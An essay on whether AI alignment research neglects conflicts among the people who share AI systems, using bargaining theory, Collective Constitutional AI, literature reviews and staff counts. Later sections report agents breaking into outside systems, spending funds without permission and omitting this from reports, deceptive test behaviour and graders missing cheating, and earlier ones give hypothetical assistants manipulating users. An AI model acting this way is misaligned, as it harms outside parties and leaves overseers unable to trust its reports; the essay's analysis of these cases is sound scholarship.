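The researchers first ran the agent in a world where every move succeeded. It set off for goal 2, but each successful move multiplied the second owner's weight, relative to the first owner's, by 0.8. After eight moves that weight had shrunk to about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. Judging by his own beliefs, the second owner would have stayed hopeful until the agent turned, when his expected reward fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first owner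 lost faster. He had been certain that no move would fail, so the first failure permanently cut his weight to zero.

The simulated owners couldn't quit, so Desai and colleagues could show when an owner would be tempted to quit but not whether he would. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts might make negotiations more successful if the owners remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case of owners who keep some control over the machine, as the lower village does because it knows where the gate is.

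The villages could promise the loser a minimum share. If this stopped the machine from following the efficient rule, another deal would, by each village's own forecast, leave one of them better off and neither worse off. But the villages might still keep to the less efficient deal after a wet Monday.

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar raise a different objection in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). They welcome the theorem as a partial solution but call it "somewhat cruel", since values can lose influence merely because the party that holds them predicts badly. The village that can afford a meteorologist therefore has an advantage. A party with simple values also has one if working out what one values and predicting the world draw on the same limited thinking time.

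None of this requires the villages to change their minds. Critch and Russell assume that each owner already knows what the other believes and sees no reason to revise its own view. The machine can still help them compromise when they can no longer persuade each other. Critch mainly wanted to make sharing one powerful AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build two. If that worked, it would do a great deal for peace, even between people who still disagreed about most things.

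### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask a sample of Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, and then to train a language model on the result (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

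The sample of 1,002 adults, all at least somewhat familiar with generative AI, matched the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used a version of Polis, the program used in the Taiwanese Uber dispute, to vote on each other's statements about how an AI should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

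Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the team estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement in this example would be left out even though a majority of each group agreed with it.

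*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula requires more than a simple majority in each group, since neither probability can exceed 1 and both must therefore be at least 0.723. But it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. If one person in ten objects to a statement, and the objectors are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

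The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

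The public's model also matched the opinions of every American political group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. That would fit the participants' request for impartiality.

The participants hadn't disagreed much about chatbots to begin with. On a scale from 0 (everybody votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25. Statements that sharply divided the two groups fell below the cut-off. Participants voted on each other's proposals but didn't bargain over them. The exercise therefore identified existing agreement and did little to test what a machine should do without it. In a newer approach, *generative social choice*, AI systems draft statements that opposed groups can accept.

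Some principles in the constitution still conflicted. The team chose each principle independently and left the model to trade them off, so a person who voted for both honesty and kindness never said which should take priority when the two conflicted. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) still reported that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

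OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had meanwhile run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, more international study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

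OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to its rules, but did not check the final proposals with the participants. It treated the public's input as advice and decided for itself, adopting some changes, postponing others and setting others aside. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. Tang's questions about public feedback on a model's constitution apply to both companies.

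OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone where participants are divided, and it suggests that future work could define several. Having several defaults makes sense for chatbots, because one villager can have a blunt assistant while her neighbour has a polite one, but the gate can have only one setting at a time.

### Principals who are divided themselves

In the cases so far, every owner has known what it wanted. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that individuals and groups often have internal conflicts, and that most proposals for aligning AI ignore this. In their simple model, a principal has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure for turning those goals into action. The principal could be a woman torn between her work and her family, or a village council that has factions and decides by vote. An AI system that tries to do what such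 a principal wants could aim at several different things.

The system could follow whatever the procedure produces, as a gate system does when it obeys the council's vote. But votes represent people's preferences imperfectly, and a capable system that learns how the council decides its votes might try to win approval by changing the council. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of a user who asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. The assistant could do this by making her stop caring about her friends, family, sports and art.

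The system could instead serve the parts directly, perhaps by finding a better bargain between the factions than the council did. It may then override how the principal actually makes decisions. In another of their examples, a user asks the assistant to choose a destination for a holiday with a partner. The assistant works out that the user would want to leave him after enough reflection, and books somewhere horrible to cause the break-up.

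A system could also learn a model of the whole principal, including both its parts and its procedure, and reason from that model. As the system became more capable, some parts might gain influence at the expense of others without anyone having chosen which.

In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Kulveit and Hadshar presume that he wanted to stay married. But he also wanted a great story, and the conversation gave him one.

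Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that researchers can't leave this problem for later, more powerful AI systems to solve. They think *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, at least addresses the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could build.

A commenter, Patodesu, replied that the post contains two problems, conflict between people and conflict within one person. The woman torn between work and family may be unhappy with whatever she decides, but two people in conflict can also hire lawyers or break the gate.

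### Whether the two problems can be separated

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix starts from the economics of principals and agents and places misalignment on three axes. The *objectives* axis is about whether the goal written into a system matches the true one. The gate that kept both channels level by emptying them failed on this axis. The *information* axis is about whether people can observe and check what the system does. If the villagers can't read the gate's records, it could give them less than their share of water for years. The *principals* axis is about whose goals count. A gate that serves the upper village perfectly may still fail the lower one.

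Progress on one axis can cause trouble on another. For example, giving more people a say makes the system's goal harder to specify. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, where software sends officers to places where the police have made many arrests. Arrest records reflect where the police have been at least as much as where crime happens, so more patrols lead to more arrests, which bring more patrols. The people who live in the heavily patrolled areas are the least able to correct the software.

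LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance and that it is a mistake to talk of "solving" it. This doesn't imply that human-machine and human-human alignment are one problem. He calls the axes analytically separable, though not empirically independent. In the village example, a gate was faulty without causing a quarrel, and the villages also quarrelled over a gate that worked.

Kulveit and Hadshar show that "aligned with the villages" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses how to combine the villages' wishes. But an engineer, a court or a conqueror could make that choice without the villagers agreeing on anything. To this extent, their argument shows only that aggregation is hard, as Arrow's theorem would suggest.

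The stronger evidence that the two problems are entangled is that failures in one can cause failures in the other. A powerful machine gives people something new to fight over, as Critch and Krueger predict. An owner who loses a bet may stop honouring the contract, and then the machine can no longer serve either side. A system that seeks the council's approval may set the factions against each other to get it. An engineer who ignored how the villagers get along would miss all of these failures, even if his gate followed its instructions perfectly.

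People may therefore need to accept the rule a machine uses to combine their wishes, unless somebody can force it on them. LaCroix argues that alignment takes more than agreement on a fair procedure for dealing with disagreements about values, because a fair procedure doesn't fix badly specified goals or make an opaque system easier to check. He also doubts that real procedures are ever completely fair, because some people have more power, expertise and information than others. On the river, the upper village has more voters, and if it also employs the engineers, it will have more say in how the machine counts the votes.

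## Where research effort goes and what explains it

Alignment researchers have studied machines far more than disagreements among the people who share them. Three literature reviews support this, but none was designed to compare the two problems, and all three searched where papers about machines were easiest to find.

### What the literature reviews counted

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, Jack McKinlay and three colleagues searched a large academic database for papers on value alignment and human preferences published up to November 2023. The social contract and multi-agent systems kept coming up, so they searched for those too. The searches returned 734 papers. After screening these and adding others from bibliographies, they had 172. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 and the full text of 85, labelling passages by subject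 and grouping the labels into themes.

McKinlay and colleagues found six themes: researchers' motives and approaches, the challenges of value alignment, values themselves, how people and AI systems think, teams of people and machines, and the design of aligned systems. None is about people reaching agreement with each other. The theme on values includes aggregation, and their definition of value alignment includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups, but both treat conflict between people as a difficulty for whoever builds the system.

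Their method made this result likely. They kept only papers that the database tagged as computer science, and when choosing the 85 they favoured papers on building systems over papers on governance. A study of how farmers settle water disputes would have had little chance of being included.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what researchers mean by values. They started from four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and collected 576 later papers that cite them. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central subject. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent didn't refer to any specific group whose values the AI should follow.

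The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers also explains part of this result. Training on human feedback usually means asking people which of two answers they prefer, so papers that cite the founding work on it will tend to deal with preferences.

Smart and colleagues also report that most of the papers treated values as a matter for individuals rather than communities. The one exception they mention used groups of four or five people. Of their findings, this one bears most directly on human-human alignment, but it is also the least reliable. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed on this question 61 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.03. They agreed 80 per cent of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it meant, with a kappa of 0.30.

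### Two-way alignment

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers from human-computer interaction, machine learning and natural language processing, mostly published between 2019 and January 2024. They argue that researchers often treat alignment as a fixed, one-way process of fitting AI systems to people, even though people's aims change as they use AI. They therefore propose *bidirectional human-AI alignment*, which adds "aligning humans to AI" to the usual "aligning AI to humans".

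The added direction is about how people adapt to machines, not how they align with each other. Shen and colleagues want people to be able to understand AI systems, criticise them, work with them and adjust to the changes they bring. A farmer in the lower village might learn to read the gate's records and to object when the gate makes a mistake. This would help her in a dispute with the gate's operator, but she and the farmers upstream could all learn to read the records expertly and still disagree about who should get the water.

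Shen and colleagues do recognise that groups hold different and sometimes opposed values. They suggest aggregating individual views fairly to choose the principles an AI system should follow. Like Smart and colleagues, they found that many papers are about humans in general and don't specify which humans.

### Staff, papers and money

Literature reviews count papers, but a paper may take a weekend or several years of work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time staff work on each research agenda in the field. The table shows the review's five largest estimates that start at 100 or more, followed by all six agendas the review groups under "Multi-agent first".

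| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 | Adjusting models by improving their output |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | Working out how a model computes its answers |
| Safeguards | 100 or more | Building filters and monitors around a model |
| Capability evaluations | 100 or more | Testing what models can do |
| Red-teaming | 100 or more | Attacking models to find their weaknesses |
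| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 | Testing and auditing groups of AI systems |
| Aligned to who? | 5–15 | Taking account of many cultures and communities |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | Modelling how AI systems deal with each other |
| Aligning to the social contract | 5–10 | Deriving rules for AI from civic principles |
| Aligning what? | 5–10 | Treating institutions and economies as things to align |
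| Aligning to context | 5 | Fitting AI to roles in good human practices |

The six multi-agent estimates add up to between 40 and 65 staff. Iterative alignment alone has about eight times the higher figure. The true multi-agent total is probably lower, because Arb Research counts the same people under several agendas. Andrew Critch, for example, appears under three of the six.

Few of these people work mainly on bringing humans into agreement. The two agendas on multiple AIs, with 20 to 25 of the staff, are about how machines behave towards each other. "Aligned to who?" is largely about whose values a machine should follow. The agenda "Aligning what?" comes closest because it treats AI-assisted institutions and cultural systems as possible subjects of alignment, but it also covers conflicting drives inside a single AI.

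These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, says it lacks specialist knowledge of almost all of them, and describes the figure for iterative alignment as more than 500 "in some sense". An error of a few people could double or halve the smallest estimates, but only a much larger error would close the gap with iterative alignment.

The field also neglects some questions about machines that don't involve several parties. Arb Research estimates that 3 people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what aligns them. It estimates that 1 to 10 work on heuristic explanations, an attempt to predict when a neural network will behave in extreme ways. Most of the largest teams train, test or guard models that companies already have, while many kinds of theoretical work have few staff.

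Counting papers makes the gap look smaller. Arb Research lists 62 outputs under the six multi-agent agendas, a few of them twice, compared with 57 for red-teaming and 33 for reverse engineering. These lists are selective, but they suggest that the multi-agent agendas produce many papers for their size. Staff who train commercial models may publish only a small part of their work, so paper counts may understate the share of effort that goes into aligning machines.

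Funding is harder to compare, because Arb Research names funders but seldom gives amounts. Most of the AI industry funds iterative alignment. The six multi-agent agendas are funded by a mix of foundations, public bodies, companies and individuals, and Google DeepMind is listed as a funder of four. Smart and colleagues mention a £15 million fund for alignment research at the UK's AI Security Institute, but one programme's total doesn't show how the field divides its money between the two problems.

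### Other fields already study human conflict

Economists, lawyers, political scientists and mediators have worked on human conflict since long before anyone worried about AI. Condorcet, Arrow and Harsanyi all studied how to combine people's votes or preferences. Hadfield's account of how groups enforce rules draws on law and political science. If all of this and the daily work of courts and diplomats count as aligning people with each other, far more people work on that than on aligning machines.

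The reviews had little chance of finding them. McKinlay and colleagues kept to computer science, Shen and colleagues to computing and neighbouring fields, and Smart and colleagues to papers that cite four works on training AI. Arb Research counts technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and leaves out policy, strategy and legislation. These choices are defensible for reviews of AI research, but they mean the size of the gap depends on which fields one counts.

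People in general therefore do not neglect human conflict. AI alignment researchers do mostly study AI, but that is true almost by definition. A narrower and more useful comparison is between the number of people who study how AI could help humans agree, compromise or cooperate and the number who study how to make AI do as it is told.

Arb Research's estimates suggest that the first group is small within technical AI safety, but they leave out many people who belong in it. The civil servants who used Polis in the Uber dispute weren't doing technical safety research. Arb Research also sets aside work closer to products, which might exclude the engineers who maintain Community Notes. A political scientist who tests an AI mediator may never call that work alignment. The emphasis on machines is real within the alignment field, but these counts don't measure its size across all fields.

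### Causes and justifications

Explaining this emphasis doesn't settle whether it is right. Suppose a company pays an engineer to make the gate obedient because obedient gates sell. Her salary explains why she does the work, but the work could still be the most urgent thing anyone can do for the river. She may also have an excellent argument for the work that she found only after taking the job, in which case the argument doesn't explain why she took it.

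The main arguments for aligning machines first, such as the danger of losing control of a powerful system, have to be judged on their merits, whatever led researchers to them. Critics often treat the causes of this emphasis as if they discredited it, and defenders sometimes assume that researchers chose it because of the best argument for it.

### Fear of machines that people can't control

McKinlay and colleagues examined the reasons authors give for studying value alignment by collecting passages about motives, identifying the most frequent terms, and reading the passages. They judged autonomy, a machine's ability to act without human direction, to be one of the most prominent concerns. Authors worried that an autonomous system would meet situations its designers had not foreseen, that people would be unable to correct it, and that dealing with it would change people's values for the worse.

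Shen and colleagues trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. But McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on value alignment began to appear in earnest only around 2015.

Some researchers have explicitly set human disagreement aside because of such fears. Smart and colleagues quote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns and colleagues (2023), which is about supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The paper assumes that researchers needn't solve hard questions about human values and how to aggregate them before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Putting those questions off could be reasonable for someone who thinks a catastrophe might come soon.

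Fear of uncontrolled machines motivates many alignment researchers, and some have postponed questions about human values for that reason. Both points are documented, but the claim that this fear accounts for most of the emphasis is conjecture. Smart and colleagues found talk of superintelligence or catastrophe in only a subset of the papers they examined, and they don't say how large it was. Fear of catastrophe can also lead researchers to study human conflict, depending on where they expect the catastrophe to come from. Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction when they argued for more attention to cases with several people and several AI systems.

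### Researchers' training

People tend to see the problems they were trained to solve. An engineer may see a sluice as a control problem, while a lawyer may see a dispute over water rights. If most alignment researchers trained as engineers or computer scientists, that could explain much of what they study.

Smart and colleagues quote the claim in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that proposals from the AI safety community "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". Shazeda Ahmed co-wrote both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. Smart and colleagues add that alignment research has so far ignored anthropology, which they think has more theory and data on human values than perhaps any other field.

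Gabriel, a philosopher, and Hadfield, an economist who taught law, fit the explanation, since both write about how people who differ can live under common rules. But two people are a small sample, and they may have chosen their fields because they already cared about such questions.

Smart and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the papers in their sample used utility maximisation, and they blame this on a narrow economic view of human nature. But economists also developed much of the theory of bargaining and collective choice, so borrowing from economics can't by itself explain why alignment researchers adopted its model of a single person's preferences more readily than its work on conflict between people.

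These reviews document the narrow range of methods fairly well, at least for the kinds of papers they collected. The claim that researchers' training caused it is still conjecture. Comparing the topics chosen by researchers who have different training but the same funding and employer would give better evidence, but none of the reviews does this.

### What customers will pay for

Companies need models that do what customers ask, within limits, so they have a commercial reason to pay for at least one kind of alignment. Arb Research reports that post-training teams do the work on iterative alignment in most AI companies. Iterative alignment is also by far the largest agenda Arb lists.

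Smart and colleagues quote the critic Jessica Dai, who argues that because of financial incentives "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". They also present alignment as a selling point for the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. They say Parliament chose the models because Anthropic claimed that its Constitutional AI was aligned with human values, though nobody had independently evaluated the method. Their source is an article by their co-author Kris Shrishak.

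A product that helps people agree may be harder to sell than one that serves a single side. If two villages share a water supply, the upper village would gladly pay for a negotiator that gets it more water. It has less reason to pay for a mediator that might persuade it to take less, and the lower village won't trust a mediator that the upper village has bought. This is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it. People already pay human mediators, often jointly, because a long quarrel costs both sides more. Companies also spend some money on questions involving many people, as Anthropic did with its public constitution and Google DeepMind does by funding multi-agent work.

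Companies employ many of the people who work on alignment and profit from models that follow instructions. Both facts are documented, but the claim that this draws effort away from research on human conflict is conjecture. Without commercial demand, many of the 500 or more people working on iterative alignment might have worked outside AI safety. In that case, the demand would have expanded research on machines without shrinking research on human agreement.

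### One model and one rater

Researchers can find out whether a person likes an answer much more easily than whether two villages have made peace. In the usual procedure that Smart and colleagues describe, a rater only chooses the better of two answers, and researchers can repeat this thousands of times. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, and that number was usually below 100.

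To test a mediator for the two villages, researchers would need people from both sides who really disagree. They would have to measure participants' views before and after the mediation, check that nobody felt pressured into agreeing, and ideally return in August to see whether the agreement had lasted through the dry season. They would also need several pairs of villages, since a single pair might have settled its quarrel without the mediator.

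There is direct evidence that convenience affects how alignment researchers work. Smart and colleagues found papers in which researchers said they replaced human raters with AI systems because using people was too expensive or slow. Other researchers reused datasets, especially one that Anthropic built around helpful and harmless answers. With such a dataset, a researcher can test a new training method without recruiting anyone.

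This evidence shows how researchers study alignment once they have chosen the subject, but only indirectly why they chose it. Someone who prefers an AI rater to a hundred human ones would probably also prefer a laboratory test to a year of fieldwork in two villages, but the papers don't show that anyone rejected a study of human conflict for that reason. Ease of measurement is also hard to separate from commercial demand, because the ratings that make experiments convenient also help companies improve their products.

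The difficulty can't be a complete barrier either. The exception that Smart and colleagues mention is a 2022 paper in which Bakker and colleagues trained language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences, in groups of four or five. A group that size is much smaller than a village, but researchers can ask every member whether the proposed agreement is acceptable.

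## The case for aligning machines first

The argument for aligning machines first is about order, and people who accept it can still think human conflict matters. Different writers have defended different parts of the argument, which has six premises in total.

1. A powerful AI system that nobody controls would defeat everyone's values, so all sides share an interest in preventing it.
2. The deadline is near.
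3. Researchers can study how to make a machine follow a target without settling whose target it is.
4. Aligned machines would help people settle the rest.
5. The machine problem yields to engineering, while human conflict has long resisted solution.
6. Others already work on human cooperation.

If uncontrolled machines are dangerous, that is a reason to work on aligning them, but it is not by itself a reason to postpone other work.

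### 1. A machine that nobody controls would defeat everyone's values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. People often respond by asking whose values the AI should follow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* that this exasperates Yudkowsky and those who agree with him, because they have just said that everybody is about to die and their listeners are "fighting over the poisoned banana". The two villages would be doing the same if they argued over who should own a gate that will permanently drain the river once somebody switches it on.

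Carlsmith grants much of this. He agrees that asking "aligned with whom?" can divide people and encourage them to race each other, and that the answer won't matter if they all die. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, in which rival families have to stop fighting over the throne because an army of the dead is marching on all of them. But he says that casting AI systems as the army of the dead assumes much of what is in dispute.

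Paul Christiano defended the premise without assuming one all-powerful machine. In his interview with AXRP, he imagined a society in which AI systems whose goals conflict with people's do almost all of the work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. He thought people might find social arrangements that thwart these systems, but his best guess was that the systems would achieve their goals and people would not.

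A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks arguments of this kind can prove too much. People's values differ too, so if adding powerful beings with different values were bad for everyone already here, ordinary population growth would be as well. The commenter doubts he would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of the world's power. He also doubts he would be worse off among 80 billion agents of human ability, nine tenths of them AIs.

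That is nine AI systems for every human, which is close to Christiano's ratio, but he and the commenter reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what the AI systems want. Christiano assumes their aims conflict with what people want, while the commenter assumes only that they have aims of their own, and makes an exception for AIs that are warlike or form a natural coalition against humans. A newcomer with strange values may still trade with you, but Yudkowsky expects AI systems so powerful that humans would have nothing to offer them and no means of defence. The objection therefore shows that different values alone don't make AI systems dangerous, but it doesn't answer the worry about systems that are both indifferent to people and far more powerful than them.

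The incidents of 2026 are evidence on the more basic question of whether AI systems exceed their authority at all. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other OpenAI agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

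In mid-October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but discovered them only months after they happened. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a less serious case in which an agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

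These agents took actions nobody had authorised, and at least one gave its overseers an incomplete account. They harmed or endangered people who were not involved in any dispute over AI, which supports the claim of a shared interest. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the agents that reached Hugging Face as trying to complete their assignment, and OpenAI was later able to halt work with its most capable systems. Agents that exceed their authority while doing a task are still quite different from machines that permanently take control from everyone.

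### 2. The deadline is near

There would be time to work on both problems if dangerous systems were a century away, but OpenAI's decision to shelve its model GPT-6.1 Astra is one reason to think they are closer. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

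Digital Trends reports that the model had also become better at completing complex tasks. If greater ability doesn't bring greater obedience, developers can't count on fixing one model's faults by building a more capable one. Engadget quotes OpenAI as writing that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

In a 2021 discussion, Christiano gave another reason for starting early. Research fields are very hard to expand quickly, and AI may improve so fast that people who wait for the danger to become obvious won't have time to deal with it.

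None of this evidence shows when a catastrophe would happen. One model that did worse than its predecessor isn't a trend, and an agent that spends test money without permission is far less dangerous than the systems Yudkowsky fears. The deadline also isn't fixed, because people decide how fast to develop AI and can agree to slow down. If the villages learn that the gate will fail in August, they can agree not to switch it on until somebody has repaired it. Such an agreement between people becomes more valuable as August approaches.

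Defenders of the premise can reply that a pause needs only a narrow agreement between a few companies and governments, who could still disagree about almost everything else. A pause also achieves little unless somebody uses the time to work on aligning the machines. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it concede that at least one agreement between people can't wait until the machines are aligned. That agreement is also hard to get. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development, but Florida's attorney general has still asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

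### 3. The target can wait

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked alignment researchers which humans they meant to align AI with. He thought they had two cases in mind, a single user, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, and all of humanity. Miller was more interested in the cases in between. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it couldn't please all of them all the time. An army might buy an AI system to advise a platoon. The officials who bought it would want victory with few avoidable casualties, but the system would learn from a lieutenant and sergeants who have careers and families to think about. Its advice would also affect enemy soldiers and civilians.

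One commenter thought the question premature, like arguing about where a rocket should go before anyone knew whether it could reach orbit or would explode on the launch pad. Miller answered that the inventors of rockets should certainly argue about where they go, especially if most people would be delighted to see rockets fired at their enemies. The commenter replied that the destination hardly matters if even a rocket meant for the stars comes down on its builders' own cities.

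The comparison works for faults that matter whatever the target is. A gate that dries out both channels is useless whether the villages want equal shares or a sixty-forty split, and a model that misreports its own actions is a problem for any honest user. The comparison works less well for Miller's household robot, which must serve five people. Perfecting a machine that serves one person isn't enough, because engineers also need a way to weigh the five people's wishes against each other. Gabriel's doubts about loading values in afterwards also apply, as does Kulveit and Hadshar's point that a divided principal gives a machine no definite target.

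Other commenters thought that people already agree on enough to begin. One said the world could be improved in ways that would please almost everyone, such as by saving someone dying of cancer. This commenter thought an AI system could do the good things that are possible and leave alone the wishes that can't all be met, such as the wish to dominate others. Another pointed out that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller was less hopeful, saying that people can't even agree to spend much public money on longevity research, and that many think death is natural and good. He added that plenty of groups, such as eco-extremists, call for human extinction.

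A third commenter didn't need an AI system to have the best values, only to rule out horrible results, perhaps by obeying the relevant authorities within the limits of human rights law. He accepted that his own government didn't share all his values, but he would object if it decided to kill him. Somebody replied that governments observe human rights law so loosely that a machine which followed it strictly would transform the world. Even a minimal target may therefore favour some people over others. But researchers can work on making a machine report accurately what it did without first settling every such case.

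A different objection is that research on machines suffers if it leaves people out. The AI researcher Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, thinks that the same principles govern agents of every size, which he calls being "scale-free". Alignment researchers could therefore learn a good deal from what economists, sociologists and political scientists know about groups of people. Carlsmith similarly recommends the human case because it has a long history and hard-won rules of thumb. If they are right, an engineer may learn how to supervise a machine by studying how voters supervise a government. The premise still holds, because she wouldn't have to decide whose target the machine should follow, but she would have a reason to study human cooperation now rather than later.

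### 4. Aligned machines would help people settle the rest

Some people who replied to Miller expected AI to deal with the conflicts he described. One wrote that a superintelligent system aligned with humanity as a whole could solve the smaller cases. Another described a fallback plan, which he associated with Yudkowsky's institute, in which researchers would align a machine just well enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Humanity could then take its time with everything else. Both plans give enormous power to one machine, and other people would have good reason to fear whoever controlled it.

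A more modest version of the argument assumes only that AI systems serve their own owners well. In a 2021 online discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could ask such systems to design more cooperative ones. The AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments about what they could lose in a war or an unregulated race, including their leaders' lives. He thought that the few leading powers could reach an agreement, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war.

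Another participant offered a counterexample. Two governments let AI systems make military decisions, wrongly believing the systems are very good at it. The systems sincerely recommend threatening immediate retaliation. Something triggers that retaliation, and the fighting moves too fast for anybody to stop it. The war destroys the world even though both systems are intent-aligned, since each tries throughout to do what its government wants.

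Shulman replied that an AI system capable enough to be trusted with such decisions should also be able to forecast this danger. The other participant wasn't convinced that leaders would choose so carefully. They might see a system do well at many other things and assume it is good at this one too, and it might take research on cooperation between AI systems to show them otherwise. Shulman accepted that, even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

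The premise also assumes that people will ask for help settling their disputes. Each village could instead ask its adviser how to get more water than the other, and an obedient adviser would help with that too. The effect of aligned machines on peace therefore depends partly on how much people wanted peace before they had the machines.

### 5. Machines yield to engineering and human conflict does not

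An engineer can rerun a faulty system with one thing changed to see whether the fault goes away. OpenAI plans to take this approach with GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget reports that the company will look for the root cause of the problems, keep the same underlying model and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. Conflicts between people are harder to study this way because nobody can rerun a war, and people's conflicting interests may never go away. Miller argued that evolution will preserve some conflict between living things as long as they reproduce and compete for limited resources.

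But the engineering has gone less smoothly than this suggests. Training by reward may have contributed to the incidents of 2026. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports a hypothesis from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that when a grading program doesn't detect an agent's cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again. In one of the June incidents, an agent downloaded hospital data without authorisation, and the AI model that graded its work didn't consistently flag this.

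Correcting one fault can also make another worse. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished, but the new model was more likely to continue without permission. Digital Trends reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

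Engineers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing and held the model back, and a defender could answer that this is how engineering is supposed to work. That defense doesn't apply to the incidents that OpenAI discovered months later.

The premise also sets different standards for the two problems, requiring progress in aligning machines but a solution to human conflict. People have never ended conflict, but they have often limited it. Carlsmith points out that people didn't share one set of values before AI. They live together partly through checks and balances, incentives and limits on each other's power, so nobody has to find out what others would do with absolute power.

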